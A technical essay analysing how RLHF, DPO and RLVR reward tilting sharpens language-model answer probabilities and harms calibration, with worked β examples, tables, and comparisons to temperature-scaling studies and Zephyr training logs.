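*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that tilting a model's probabilities can correct a mismatch between its output and real text. The tilt multiplies the probabilities by exp(αf), where f is any numerical feature of a text. Choosing the α that minimises cross-entropy on real text makes the average of f in the model's output match its average in real text, and lowers the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the original mismatch. If there was no mismatch, the best α is zero. RLHF doesn't fit the strength of its tilt to real text or to correct answers, since developers choose β and the reward comes from people's preferences.

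A rise in cross-entropy isn't always bad either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but is miscalibrated in their sense because it gives that reply far more often than the training text does.

### Can the model predict its own answers?

Theorem 7 treats each perturbation as a change to whole strings, but a language model generates text one token at a time. To make "Ankara" a less likely answer to a question about the capital of Turkey, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has given any answer.

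Nakkiran and colleagues work out the change this requires. Let g be the chance that the model will end up giving its top answer if it writes a particular next token. The perturbation multiplies that token's probability by

1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) · g

and then renormalises. Suppose the model is 70% confident in Ankara, 30% confident in Istanbul, and needs to lower the former to 60%. If it begins with "Ankara", g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it begins with "Istanbul", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it begins with "The", which reveals nothing about the answer, g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Renormalising divides everything by 0.75, so the probability of "The" doesn't change and the correction happens later, when the model names the city.

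The formula requires c and g, so the model must be able to predict how likely it is to give its top answer, both before it starts writing and as it writes. This doesn't require predicting which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers.

This idea was tested by training a small LoRA add-on to predict Qwen2.5 base models' answers to GSM8K questions. The add-on learned from 50 sampled answers per question in a single pass. On 2,000 held-out questions, the test measured the KL divergence between the model's answer distribution and the add-on's predictions, which is zero if the predictions are perfect. Such a test can predict good or bad calibration even on questions that nobody has graded.

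A small divergence was associated with low calibration error, as the theory predicts. But there were only 15 data points, all from one model family and one question set, and nearly all the points with both high divergence and high calibration error were chain-of-thought runs. So the pattern is largely a difference between chain of thought and direct answers, and any other explanation of why chain of thought harms calibration would fit it about as well.

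The theory gives a plausible reason for that contrast. Step-by-step reasoning helps a model solve hard mathematics problems by adding computation before the answer, but for the same reason the model may be unable to predict its answer at the start. The theory doesn't determine the direction of the resulting error, which was underconfidence in base models.

For some questions, the model doesn't need the reasoning steps it writes. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that reads likely words from a model's internal activations. In one example, Gemma-3-4B-it was told to think step by step about a question whose answer was Canberra, and the tool ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds signs, within the first few reasoning tokens, of whether a solution will be correct. Neither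 result shows that a model can predict its full distribution of answers, but they suggest that chain of thought violates the condition on only some questions.

### What is proved and what is conjectured?

The equivalence in Theorem 7 is proved, including a version for models that are only approximately calibrated. Explaining why actual base models are calibrated requires two more steps, each with only partial support.

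One explanation is that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement to the loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result for networks that minimise the loss over all networks of a given size. Real training uses gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find such a network.

The other is that a perturbation is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the perturbed token probabilities from c, g and the original probabilities. The correction is therefore easy to represent, but the proof doesn't show that the model would learn it in training.

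Strictly, the theory also requires the test questions to come from the training distribution. Nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that broad pretraining data makes a model behave as if it had been trained on each test set. They expect that this assumption may fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions could make a model confidently wrong. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions came with lettered answer options. Either calibration doesn't strictly require test questions from the training distribution, or listing the options helps.

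Long texts show more clearly that cross-entropy training doesn't calibrate everything. Braverman and colleagues found that model-generated text becomes less predictable as it gets longer, when it should stay about as predictable as real text. For GPT-2, the effective number of choices per word rose from 23.7 to 61.2. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this problem in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that increasing model size helped little. They prove that the problem can be corrected without raising the loss if models can be trained to predict a text's future entropy. This correction also depends on predicting what will come later, which may be why ordinary training misses it.

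The theory applies to post-trained models only if the training loss is still a proper scoring rule. SFT on suitable data meets this condition, and the Mistral lineage fits the theory, since its calibration held up better after SFT than after DPO. For RLHF, DPO and RLVR, Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration, "although our theory does not preclude it". A reward-trained model could still be calibrated if its rewards happened to leave confidence equal to accuracy, but nothing in the standard RLHF objective corrects a gap between them.

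## What does reward tilting predict for answer probabilities?

The RLHF objective doesn't correct a gap between confidence and accuracy, and whether it creates one depends on the reward. The tilt formula gives probabilities for whole responses, but calibration concerns the probabilities of answers, so the first step is to add up the probabilities of all responses that give the same answer.

### From responses to answers

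Let π₀(a) be the total probability that the reference model gives to responses with answer a. Summing the tilted probabilities of those responses gives

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · M(a) / Z

where M(a) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses with answer a. Tilting multiplies each answer's probability by M(a) and renormalises, so an answer gains on another only if its M is larger. The formula also covers multiple-choice letters. The probability of "B" is the total for all replies that begin with "B", so a reward for the explanation after the letter can change it.

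This follows from the tilt formula by simple algebra. The nearest published version is in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which groups responses by strategy and assigns each strategy one reward. It derives a lower bound on how often the tilted model uses the best strategy. If the base model uses that strategy 10% of the time and its reward is higher than every other strategy's by at least 1, then with β = 0.1 the tilted model uses it at least 99.96% of the time.

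A reward for style can leave answer probabilities unchanged. Suppose polite responses get a reward 1 higher than others, and β is about 0.91, which makes exp(1/β) equal to 3. If 40% of the responses giving each answer are polite, M is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for every answer. Tilting then raises the share of polite responses from 40% to 67%, but it doesn't change the probability of any answer because M is the same for all of them.

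The style has to be equally common with every answer, though, and often it may not be. Pretraining text presumably contains more assertive wording around common answers than around rare ones. Suppose assertive responses earn the extra reward of 1, and they make up 60% of the responses with the top answer but 20% of those with the other answer. M is then 2.2 for the top answer and 1.4 for the other, so a confidence of 70% rises to 79% even though the reward doesn't depend on which answer a response gives.

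M also depends on how much rewards vary among responses with the same answer. For example, two equally likely answers can have the same average reward, with every response for answer A earning 0.5 and responses for answer B earning 0 or 1 with equal chance. With exp(1/β) = 3, M is 1.73 for A and 2 for B, so B rises from 50% to 54%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises B to 99%, because the tilt then gives far more weight to B's responses with reward 1. Differences in average reward between answers therefore aren't enough to predict the tilted confidence.

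### A reward for correct answers the policy can learn

The next three cases apply the tilt formula to an invented set of questions. Each question has two possible answers. The reference model is calibrated and gives its top answer a probability of 70%, so that answer is right on 70% of the questions. As before, exp(1/β) = 3, so a reward advantage of 1 triples an answer's odds. A response's reward depends only on the question and the answer it gives.

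In the first case, right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and the policy learns each question's answer separately, perhaps because training repeats the same questions many times. This is the earlier example of a perfect checker with a slightly stronger tilt. The right answer's probability rises from 70% to 87.5% where the reference model's top answer was right, and from 30% to 56.25% where it was wrong. The tuned model's top answer is therefore always right, but its average confidence is 78%, so it is underconfident by 22 percentage points.

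That result requires a tilt strong enough to make right answers more likely than the wrong ones the reference model preferred. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, two responses are equally likely after tilting when the reward advantage of one equals β times the log of the ratio of the other's reference probability to its own. Here the right answer overtakes a wrong one only if the reference model gave the wrong one less than 75%.

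Suppose the reference model is 80% confident on a second set of questions and right 80% of the time. Tilting raises its confidence to 92% when its answer is right and lowers it to 57% when its answer is wrong. The wrong answers are still its top choices, so accuracy stays at 80% while average confidence rises to 85%, which makes the model slightly overconfident on average. Yet its confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. So even with a perfect reward and a policy that learns it fully, the tilt can produce either kind of error.

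### The same reward when the policy cannot learn the answers

No reward is available on a new question, so the policy has to give the same confidence to all questions it can't distinguish, including those where its top answer is wrong. The same is true in training if the network can't memorise the answers.

Let p be the reference model's confidence, which equals its accuracy, and let q be the new probability of the top answer. The expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is 2p − 1. The slope of the KL divergence is the log-odds of q minus the log-odds of p. Setting the slope of the whole objective to zero gives

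log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β

When the top answer has probability p = 0.7, its reward advantage is 0.4 on average, which multiplies its odds by 3^0.4, or 1.55. The odds rise from 2.33 to 3.62, so its probability rises from 70% to 78%. Accuracy stays at 70%, so the model is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

This calculation averages the rewards before taking the exponential, whereas M(a) averages the exponentials. Good wordings count for more in M(a) because the policy can move probability to them from worse wordings of the same answer, though not from questions it gets wrong to questions it gets right.

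The same number follows from the tilted distributions of the individual questions. Any policy's objective falls short of the best possible value by β times the policy's KL divergence from the tilted distribution, an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states. The best shared probability therefore minimises the average divergence over the questions, which means its log-odds are the average of the questions' tilted log-odds. The top answer's tilted odds are 7 where it is right and 0.78 where it is wrong. The average log-odds are 0.7 × log 7 + 0.3 × log 0.78 = 1.29, which corresponds to a probability of 78%.

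Overconfidence increases reward here because the model samples its answers. If it samples at the calibrated 70%, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Sampling at 78% raises this to 61%, and always giving the top answer would raise it to 70%. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, find the same incentive in a model of two-answer questions where the log-odds follow a bell curve. Accuracy under sampling approaches its maximum only as the output becomes deterministic, whereas picking the most likely answer reaches that maximum without any sharpening.

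The reward in this example is exactly correctness, with no rater errors and no bonus for a confident tone. It still produces overconfidence, because a reward of 1 for a right sample and 0 for a wrong one isn't a proper scoring rule for the probability the policy gives the sampled answer. This should apply to RLVR as well as to RLHF, at least on questions whose answers the policy fails to learn.

### A reward model that repeats the base model's knowledge

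RLHF uses a learned reward model that has to estimate which answer is right. Developers usually build it from a language model much like the one they are training, so a natural case to consider is a reward model with exactly the same information about the questions as the reference model.

Suppose people compare the two answers to each question and always prefer the right one. The reward model sees a set of questions on which one answer looks 70% likely, and that answer wins 70% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference that best fits these comparisons is

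r(top) − r(other) = log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

This is the reference model's own log-odds. Up to a constant, the reward is log π₀(a), and putting it into the tilt formula gives

π\*(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(1 + 1/β)

When exp(1/β) = 3, tilting raises the odds of the top answer to the power 2.10. The odds go from 2.33 to 5.92, so the answer's probability rises from 70% to 86%, while accuracy stays at 70%.

In this case the policy can compute the reward from information it already has, without memorising anything, so the prediction is the same for training questions and new ones. It also holds for DPO, because the DPO loss fits β times the change in log-odds to the same comparisons. The change is therefore 0.85/β, as with a separate reward model.

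Here is what the two overconfident cases predict at other levels of confidence:

| Reference confidence and accuracy | Exact reward, answers not learnable | Reward model with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 70% | 78% | 86% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, a more typical value, the figures in the 70% row would be 99.2% and 99.99%. They depend on the scale of the reward as well as on β, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201 for preference-aligned models. The 0.16 gap in the table's 70% row falls in that range, but the formula could match almost any gap if β is free to vary.

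The reward model in this example is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of people's choices. The error comes from counting the same evidence twice. In the Bayesian reading of the tilt, the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies new evidence, but the reward here contains only evidence that the reference model already reflects.

If the reference model and the reward model rely on independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, tilting with β = 1 gives a probability of 84% when the two agree. The answer they agree on is right 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time. When they disagree, the tilt gives 50%, which also matches the accuracy. The tuned model is therefore perfectly calibrated, provided it can learn the reward model's score for each question. If both models instead have the same information, they always agree, so the tilt gives 84% every time, but the answer is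 right only 70% of the time.

Real reward models probably fall between these extremes. Training on comparisons may have given them some facts that the reference model lacks, but two networks with similar pretraining will share most of their knowledge and many of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues make a related point about accuracy. In their bell-curve example, pooling more and more models with independent errors brings accuracy towards 100%, but accuracy levels off below 100% when the errors are correlated.

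### Ties and long lists of possible answers

The doubling-up effect weakens when comparisons are less informative. If raters recognise the right answer only half the time and otherwise choose at random, the top answer wins 60% of comparisons. The reward difference then falls from 0.85 to 0.41, and the tilt raises 70% to 78% instead of 86%.

With more than two answers, some comparisons are between two wrong ones. Suppose the reference model gives 70% to one of four options and 10% to each of the others. If people choose at random when both options are wrong, the top option beats any other 80% of the time, because it is right 70% of the time and wins half of the 20% of cases where neither is right. The reward difference is then log 4, or 1.39, while the reference model's log-odds are log 7, or 1.95. Tilting raises the top option to 91%, compared with 95% if the reward difference matched the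 log-odds. If people skip the pairs they can't decide, the top option wins seven of every eight remaining comparisons, so the reward difference rises to log 7 and tilting raises the top option to the full 95%.

If raters choose at random when both answers are wrong, the tilt's effect can almost disappear on open questions with many plausible answers. When one answer has a probability of 4% and another 1%, both are wrong in nearly every comparison, so the likelier one wins only 51.5% of the time. That gives a reward difference of 0.06, which is small next to the log of their probability ratio, 1.39. This version of the tilt should therefore change confidence most on questions with only a few plausible answers. Most multiple-choice benchmarks use such questions, but people rating chat responses seldom see questions in that form.

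### Why this is the same as a lower temperature

Sampling temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities after training. At temperature T, the sampler raises every token probability to the power 1/T and renormalises. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours likely tokens.

Wang and colleagues prove the link to rewards. Their objective adds a multiple of the reference model's log-probability to an ordinary reward, with a KL penalty as usual. The optimum, which they call the "tempered and tilted" distribution, is

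π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β)

where γ is 1 plus the weight on the log-probability divided by β. The log-probability term does nothing except replace the reference model by a sharper copy of itself. The proof takes one line, since exp(log π₀(y) / β) is just π₀(y) to the power 1/β, which combines with the π₀(y) already in the formula.

The reward model that repeats the base model's knowledge is the special case with weight 1 and no other reward. Its γ is 1 + 1/β, and the matching temperature is β/(1 + β), or 0.48 in the worked example. For single-token answers in that example, sampling from the tuned model at a temperature of 2.10 would exactly restore the reference model's probabilities and calibration.

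The exact reward with unlearnable answers doesn't act like a single temperature at all confidence levels. Near 50% it resembles a power of 1 + 1/(2β), so it sharpens about half as much as the redundant reward model. At high confidence, the factor by which it multiplies the odds levels off, because the average reward advantage can't exceed 1. With exp(1/β) = 3, that factor is never more than 3, while the redundant reward model multiplies the odds by 11 at 90% confidence. Measurements across confidence levels could in principle distinguish the two.

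For answers longer than one token, the tilt acts like a lower temperature on whole texts, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows is different from a lower temperature on each token. In the paper's example, the possible two-token texts are "ab", "ba" and "bb", with relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, so the first token is "a" 44% of the time. Squaring the weights of whole texts gives 0.16 for "a" and 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 for "b", so "a" rises to 56%. Token-level sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead squares the first token's total weights, 0.40 and 0.50, which gives 0.16 and 0.25, so "a" falls to 39%.

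*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that token-level sampling, which renormalises at every step, matches sequence-level sampling only when the product of the normalising constants is the same for every text. This is always true for single-token answers.

If "a" and "b" in the example stand for two answers, sharpening can also affect accuracy. Answer "b" is more likely in the reference model, but sharpening whole texts penalises it for having two wordings. In general, splitting an answer's probability equally among K wordings divides its weight after sharpening by K^(γ − 1). A reward based on the log-probability of the answer preserves the most likely answer, while one based on the log-probability of the text can replace it with an answer that has fewer wordings.

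Some researchers sharpen models this way deliberately. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the base model's log-probability of a whole response as the reward in KL-regularised training, and note that the optimum approaches the single most likely response as β goes to zero. They also tested sharpening without training, by drawing 50 responses and keeping the most likely one. Across many combinations of models and tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. Karan and Du found that approximate sampling from a sharpened base model nearly matched GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. These gains are compatible with a loss of calibration. On long solutions, sharpening whole texts can change which answer is most likely, and if likely solutions tend to be right, accuracy rises along with confidence.

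### Do people prefer text the base model finds likely?

People's tastes could also add a log-probability term to the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and cite findings from psychology that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. In their model, the reward is the true usefulness of a response plus α times its log-probability under the base model, so the tilted distribution includes the base model's probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. When many responses are equally useful, as with jokes, the log-probability term favours the most typical one.

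To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, computed each response's average log-probability per token, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model of which response had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below the mean difference in log-probability to one above raised a response's chance of having the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they instead used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

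They ran a simpler check on four more preference datasets with five base models, counting how often the base model rated the preferred response as more likely. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The response pairs weren't matched for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

The association seems solid, but it is less certain that it reflects a bias. Matching on correctness doesn't hold clarity or completeness fixed, and a clear, complete response may be both more helpful and more probable. Part of the estimated α could then reflect real quality.

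A larger problem with applying α to answer confidence is that the tilt formula needs the log-probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average per token. Suppose two 100-token responses differ only in the answer, which is one token, and the reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%. The responses' total log-probabilities differ by 0.85 and their averages by 0.0085. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a reward based on the average raises the probability of the more likely answer from 70% to 71%. If the same α applied to the total, γ would be 6.7 and that probability would rise to 99.7%.

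We can't tell from the regression which is closer to the truth for answers, because it didn't isolate the answer tokens. Raters might well give the answer more weight than a connecting phrase. The study is good evidence that reward data contains a log-probability term, but not of how much that term sharpens answer probabilities. The redundant reward model produces such a term for a different reason, and would do so even if raters had no preference for typical text.

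### Targets that are concentrated by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even when the optimiser works correctly, because the usual settings define a target distribution with most of its probability in one place. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, if two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target distribution makes the higher-reward response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other.

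When all acceptable responses earn the same reward, as in RLVR, concentration among them comes from the reference model. The tilt preserves their relative odds, so lowering β doesn't make a rare correct response more likely relative to a common one.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Reward tilting explains the preference for 1 but not the whole result. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the tilted target keeps the base model's odds between them, and any run that settled on 2 must have missed that target. Some of the collapse in this experiment therefore came from the training process.

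Their remedy adds β log(p_max/p) to the reward of each acceptable response, where p is the response's probability under the reference model and p_max is the probability of the most likely acceptable response. This makes all acceptable responses equally likely in the target distribution, cancelling the differences in reference probability that typicality bias would amplify. In the Qwen experiment, many of the runs with this change produced the two numbers about equally often. The remedy wouldn't restore calibration on a question with one right answer, because there would be no second acceptable answer whose reward it could raise.

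*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also attributes the problem to the KL-regularised objective. It calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different regulariser meant to make the model's probabilities match people's preferences.

Concentrating probability on one answer doesn't necessarily make a model miscalibrated, however. If that answer is always right, a model that gives it all the probability is perfectly calibrated. Tilting can harm calibration when reward differences are large compared with β but only loosely related to which answers are correct. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 caused only by noise in the reward model is enough to make the tuned model virtually certain.

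The exponential form also assumes that training penalises the usual KL divergence, averaged over the policy's own responses. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect have used the divergence averaged over the reference model's responses. In that case, a response's optimal probability is its reference probability times β, divided by a constant minus the reward. In the first worked case, where the policy learns the right answers, this would raise a correct answer's probability from 70% to 84%, instead of to 87.5% under the usual penalty. With β = 0.1, the figures would be 97.2% and 99.998%. Both optima approach certainty as β shrinks, but the wrong answer's probability falls only in proportion to β under the alternative penalty, and exponentially in 1/β under the usual one.

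Not all post-trained models give overly uniform responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides how often two samples from a model agree by how often two human responses agree. On three social surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their responses were more uniform than people's. On programming problems, where the ratio used the similarity between two solutions instead, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. This doesn't contradict the tilt formula, which predicts how a model differs from its reference model, not from people. A model could become sharper in post-training and still give more varied responses than people if its reference model's responses were even more varied.

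## Does the measured distortion have the shape that tilting predicts?

Nobody can refute the tilt formula by comparing only the reference model and the tuned model. Take any policy π that gives every response a nonzero probability, and define the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Putting this reward into the tilt formula gives back π exactly. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 70% probability and the tuned model gives it 95%. With β = 1, a reward advantage of 2.10 accounts for the change. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.21 also accounts for it. A model damaged by random noise in its weights is also an exact tilt of the original for some strange reward.

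DPO is built on this identity. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), which argues that the two methods agree only under certain conditions, likewise writes reward differences as log-probability ratios. The "rewards" logged in a DPO run are therefore computed from the policy, so they aren't independent evidence that the policy is the right tilt. Theoretical work often assumes the tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), for example, calls it a "simplifying assumption" about post-training.

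The tilt account can be tested only if the reward and β come from something other than the tuned policy, ideally the reward model and β used in training. Without those, one can assume a simple form for the reward and check whether it fits every question at once.

### A straight line in log-odds

The simplest form is sharpening, in which the reward repeats the reference model's own log-probabilities and the tilt raises every answer probability to a power γ. For two answers, this multiplies the log-odds by γ. If the reference model has confidence p and the sharpened model has confidence q, then

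log(q / (1 − q)) = γ · log(p / (1 − p))

Sharpening doesn't change which answer is on top, so accuracy stays where it was. If the reference model was calibrated, that accuracy is p, and rearranging gives

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = (1/γ) · log(q / (1 − q))

A plot of accuracy against confidence, with both axes in log-odds, should therefore be a straight line through the origin with slope 1/γ. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces this slope to a calibration test that David Cox published in 1958, in which a slope between 0 and 1 means that the "probabilities vary too much". Medical researchers still use versions of the test.

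Sampling at temperature γ undoes the sharpening on every task, because γ doesn't depend on the question. If the reference model was itself miscalibrated on some task and needed a temperature T₀ to correct it, the sharpened model needs γ · T₀. The ratio of the two temperatures should therefore be γ on every task.

With more than two answers, the points no longer fall on a single line, because the top answer's confidence after tilting also depends on how the other answers split the remaining probability. Suppose γ = 2.5 and the top answer starts at 70%. If one other answer has the remaining 30%, the top answer rises to 89%, but if three others have 10% each, it rises to 98%. Questions with the same accuracy then end up at different confidences. A temperature of 2.5 still restores the original probabilities in both cases.

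### One temperature for three evaluations

The best evidence for sharpening comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested an RLHF policy trained to be helpful and harmless. The policy looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired its calibration curves on three evaluations, with no refitting between them.

If the starting model was calibrated, RLHF raised its probabilities to a power of about 2.5, which turns 60% into 73%, 70% into 89% and 90% into 99.6%. Kadavath and colleagues add that in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF policies also scored much like an ordinary language model sampled at a lower temperature. They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature adjustment could repair.

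A repair that works on three tasks is harder to get by accident than one fitted to each task separately. It still doesn't single out the redundant reward model as the cause. An exact reward for correctness, when the policy can't learn the individual answers, gives the different curve derived in the previous section. With β = 1/3, it nearly matches a power of 2.5 over most of the range:

| Reference confidence and accuracy | Power of 2.5 | Exact reward, answers not learnable | The same, after a temperature of 2.5 |
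|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 97% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 86% |

After the correction, the second mechanism leaves an error of at most four percentage points in this range, so on the plot it would look as if the temperature had largely fixed the problem. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires many questions on which the reference model is at least 90% confident, and few studies look at that region closely.

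Temperature scaling can also correct overconfidence in models trained without any reward. Guo and colleagues popularised it for image classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A good temperature fit therefore doesn't establish that reward tilting caused the distortion.

### Do later models need more than one temperature?

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the idea that a single temperature can correct the distortion. Its method adds a small trained layer that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. On MMLU, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.298. One temperature for all tokens lowered it only to 0.270, while the adaptive method lowered it to 0.125.

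Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with responses, by minimising cross-entropy over all the response tokens. As they point out, few tokens in ordinary text contain answers or facts, so the fitted value mostly reflects the other tokens. The adaptive method was also trained with a different loss, which pushes the model towards a uniform distribution wherever its top token is wrong. With the two more standard losses they tried, the adaptive method's ECE on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226, so some of the improvement came from the loss.

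When researchers fit the temperature on the task itself, one number does far better. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, include this as a benchmark for their own method. These are the ECEs on MMLU, with the temperature fitted to labeled answers:

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | One fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
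| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.052 |

A single temperature removes 78% to 86% of the error. So within one multiple-choice benchmark, the distortion looks much like a power law, even in models with much heavier post-training than the 2022 policy.

The weak result on general text does not count against tilting either. The tilt applies to whole responses, so a token's probability changes only if choosing it affects the rewards of the responses that follow. Tilting therefore predicts strong sharpening at tokens that settle something the reward depends on and hardly any at connecting words that appear in both good and bad responses, rather than a uniform temperature over all tokens.

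A harder prediction to meet is that one correction works across tasks. Xie and colleagues applied the same fitted temperature to three benchmarks, and for Llama-2-13b-Chat it removed 57% of the ECE on TriviaQA, 23% on MMLU and 8% on TruthfulQA. These uneven reductions count against pure sharpening, but not decisively. Xie and colleagues measured confidence from option letters on MMLU and from an average over response tokens on the other two. The pretrained model may also need a different temperature on each task, in which case only the ratio of the chat model's temperature to the pretrained model's should agree across tasks. Checking that would require the pretrained model's errors, which they don't report.

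Standard practice rarely tests this prediction. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a separate temperature for every combination of model and dataset, and defends this as a light form of adaptation to each domain. This is a sensible way to get good confidence scores, but detecting a shared γ would require fitting temperatures for both the base and the tuned model on each task and comparing their ratios across tasks.

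### Where pure sharpening fails

Temperature scaling can't change a model's top answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the log-probabilities that never changes the top answer. If post-training only sharpened the reference model, both models would choose the same letter on every question.

Luo and colleagues separate the MMLU questions on which a pretrained model and its post-trained version agree from those on which they differ. They then estimate the probabilities of the answer letters at each layer of both models with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate activations. On questions where the models agree, the layers differ little, but the post-trained model ends up more confident, which the paper calls "confidence drift". On questions where they disagree, the two sets of probabilities diverge abruptly at some intermediate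 layer, which the paper calls "process drift".

The tilt formula describes only the output distribution, not how a network computes it, so the split inside the network isn't evidence against tilting. The disagreement itself is evidence against pure sharpening, however. A reward that contains information the reference model lacks can change the model's top answer. SFT can also change it, and in these models SFT came after pretraining and before any reward training.

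In one ablation, Luo and colleagues chose the temperature that brought Llama-3.1-8B's post-trained probabilities as close as possible to the pretrained model's, using no labels. Under pure sharpening, that temperature would recover the pretrained probabilities exactly, along with their calibration. Instead, the ECE fell only from 0.108 to 0.103. Fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agreed lowered the ECE to 0.078. A temperature fitted to the labels reached 0.015, so one temperature does calibrate the model well, but it isn't the one that best matches the pretrained probabilities. This is probably because the post-trained model answers some questions better, so the pretrained model's confidence is too low for it. Luo and colleagues' own method also produces a single temperature, and reaches 0.029 by additionally matching how the answer settles across the layers.

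When there are two possible answers, sharpening keeps the order of the confidences, so it shouldn't change the AUROC of the answer probability. Huang and colleagues found a near-chance AUROC of 0.51 in instruct models, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because their score came from ten samples per question. With γ = 2.5, the chance that a model that was 90% confident gives the same answer ten times in a row rises from 35% to 96%. Once almost every set of ten agrees, sampling can't show differences that are still present in the probabilities. An AUROC as low as 0.51 would require much stronger sharpening or a real loss of information. Computing the answers' exact probabilities would show which explanation is right.

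### Is the distortion the right size?

In RLHF with a separate reward model, developers can rescale the rewards, so β alone doesn't determine the strength of the tilt. DPO fixes the scale because it fits the change in log-odds directly to the preferences. With DPO, γ is therefore 1 + 1/β in the redundant case from the previous section, where raters always prefer the right answer.

The Zephyr lineage, whose calibration worsened at the DPO stage, allows a rough check. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained with β = 0.1 for three passes over the preference data. This value of β gives γ = 11, which turns 70% into 99.99%.

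The model that Nakkiran and colleagues measured, zephyr-7b-dpo-full, comes from a later recipe. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* reports that one pass with β = 0.01 performed about as well as three passes with β = 0.1. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* lists one pass and no β, but β can be calculated from the training log. Between step 100 and the end of training, the average reward of the preferred responses fell by 0.640 and their average log-probability fell by 64.0. The reward is β times the difference between a response's log-probabilities under the trained model and a fixed reference model, so β was 0.640/64.0 = 0.01.

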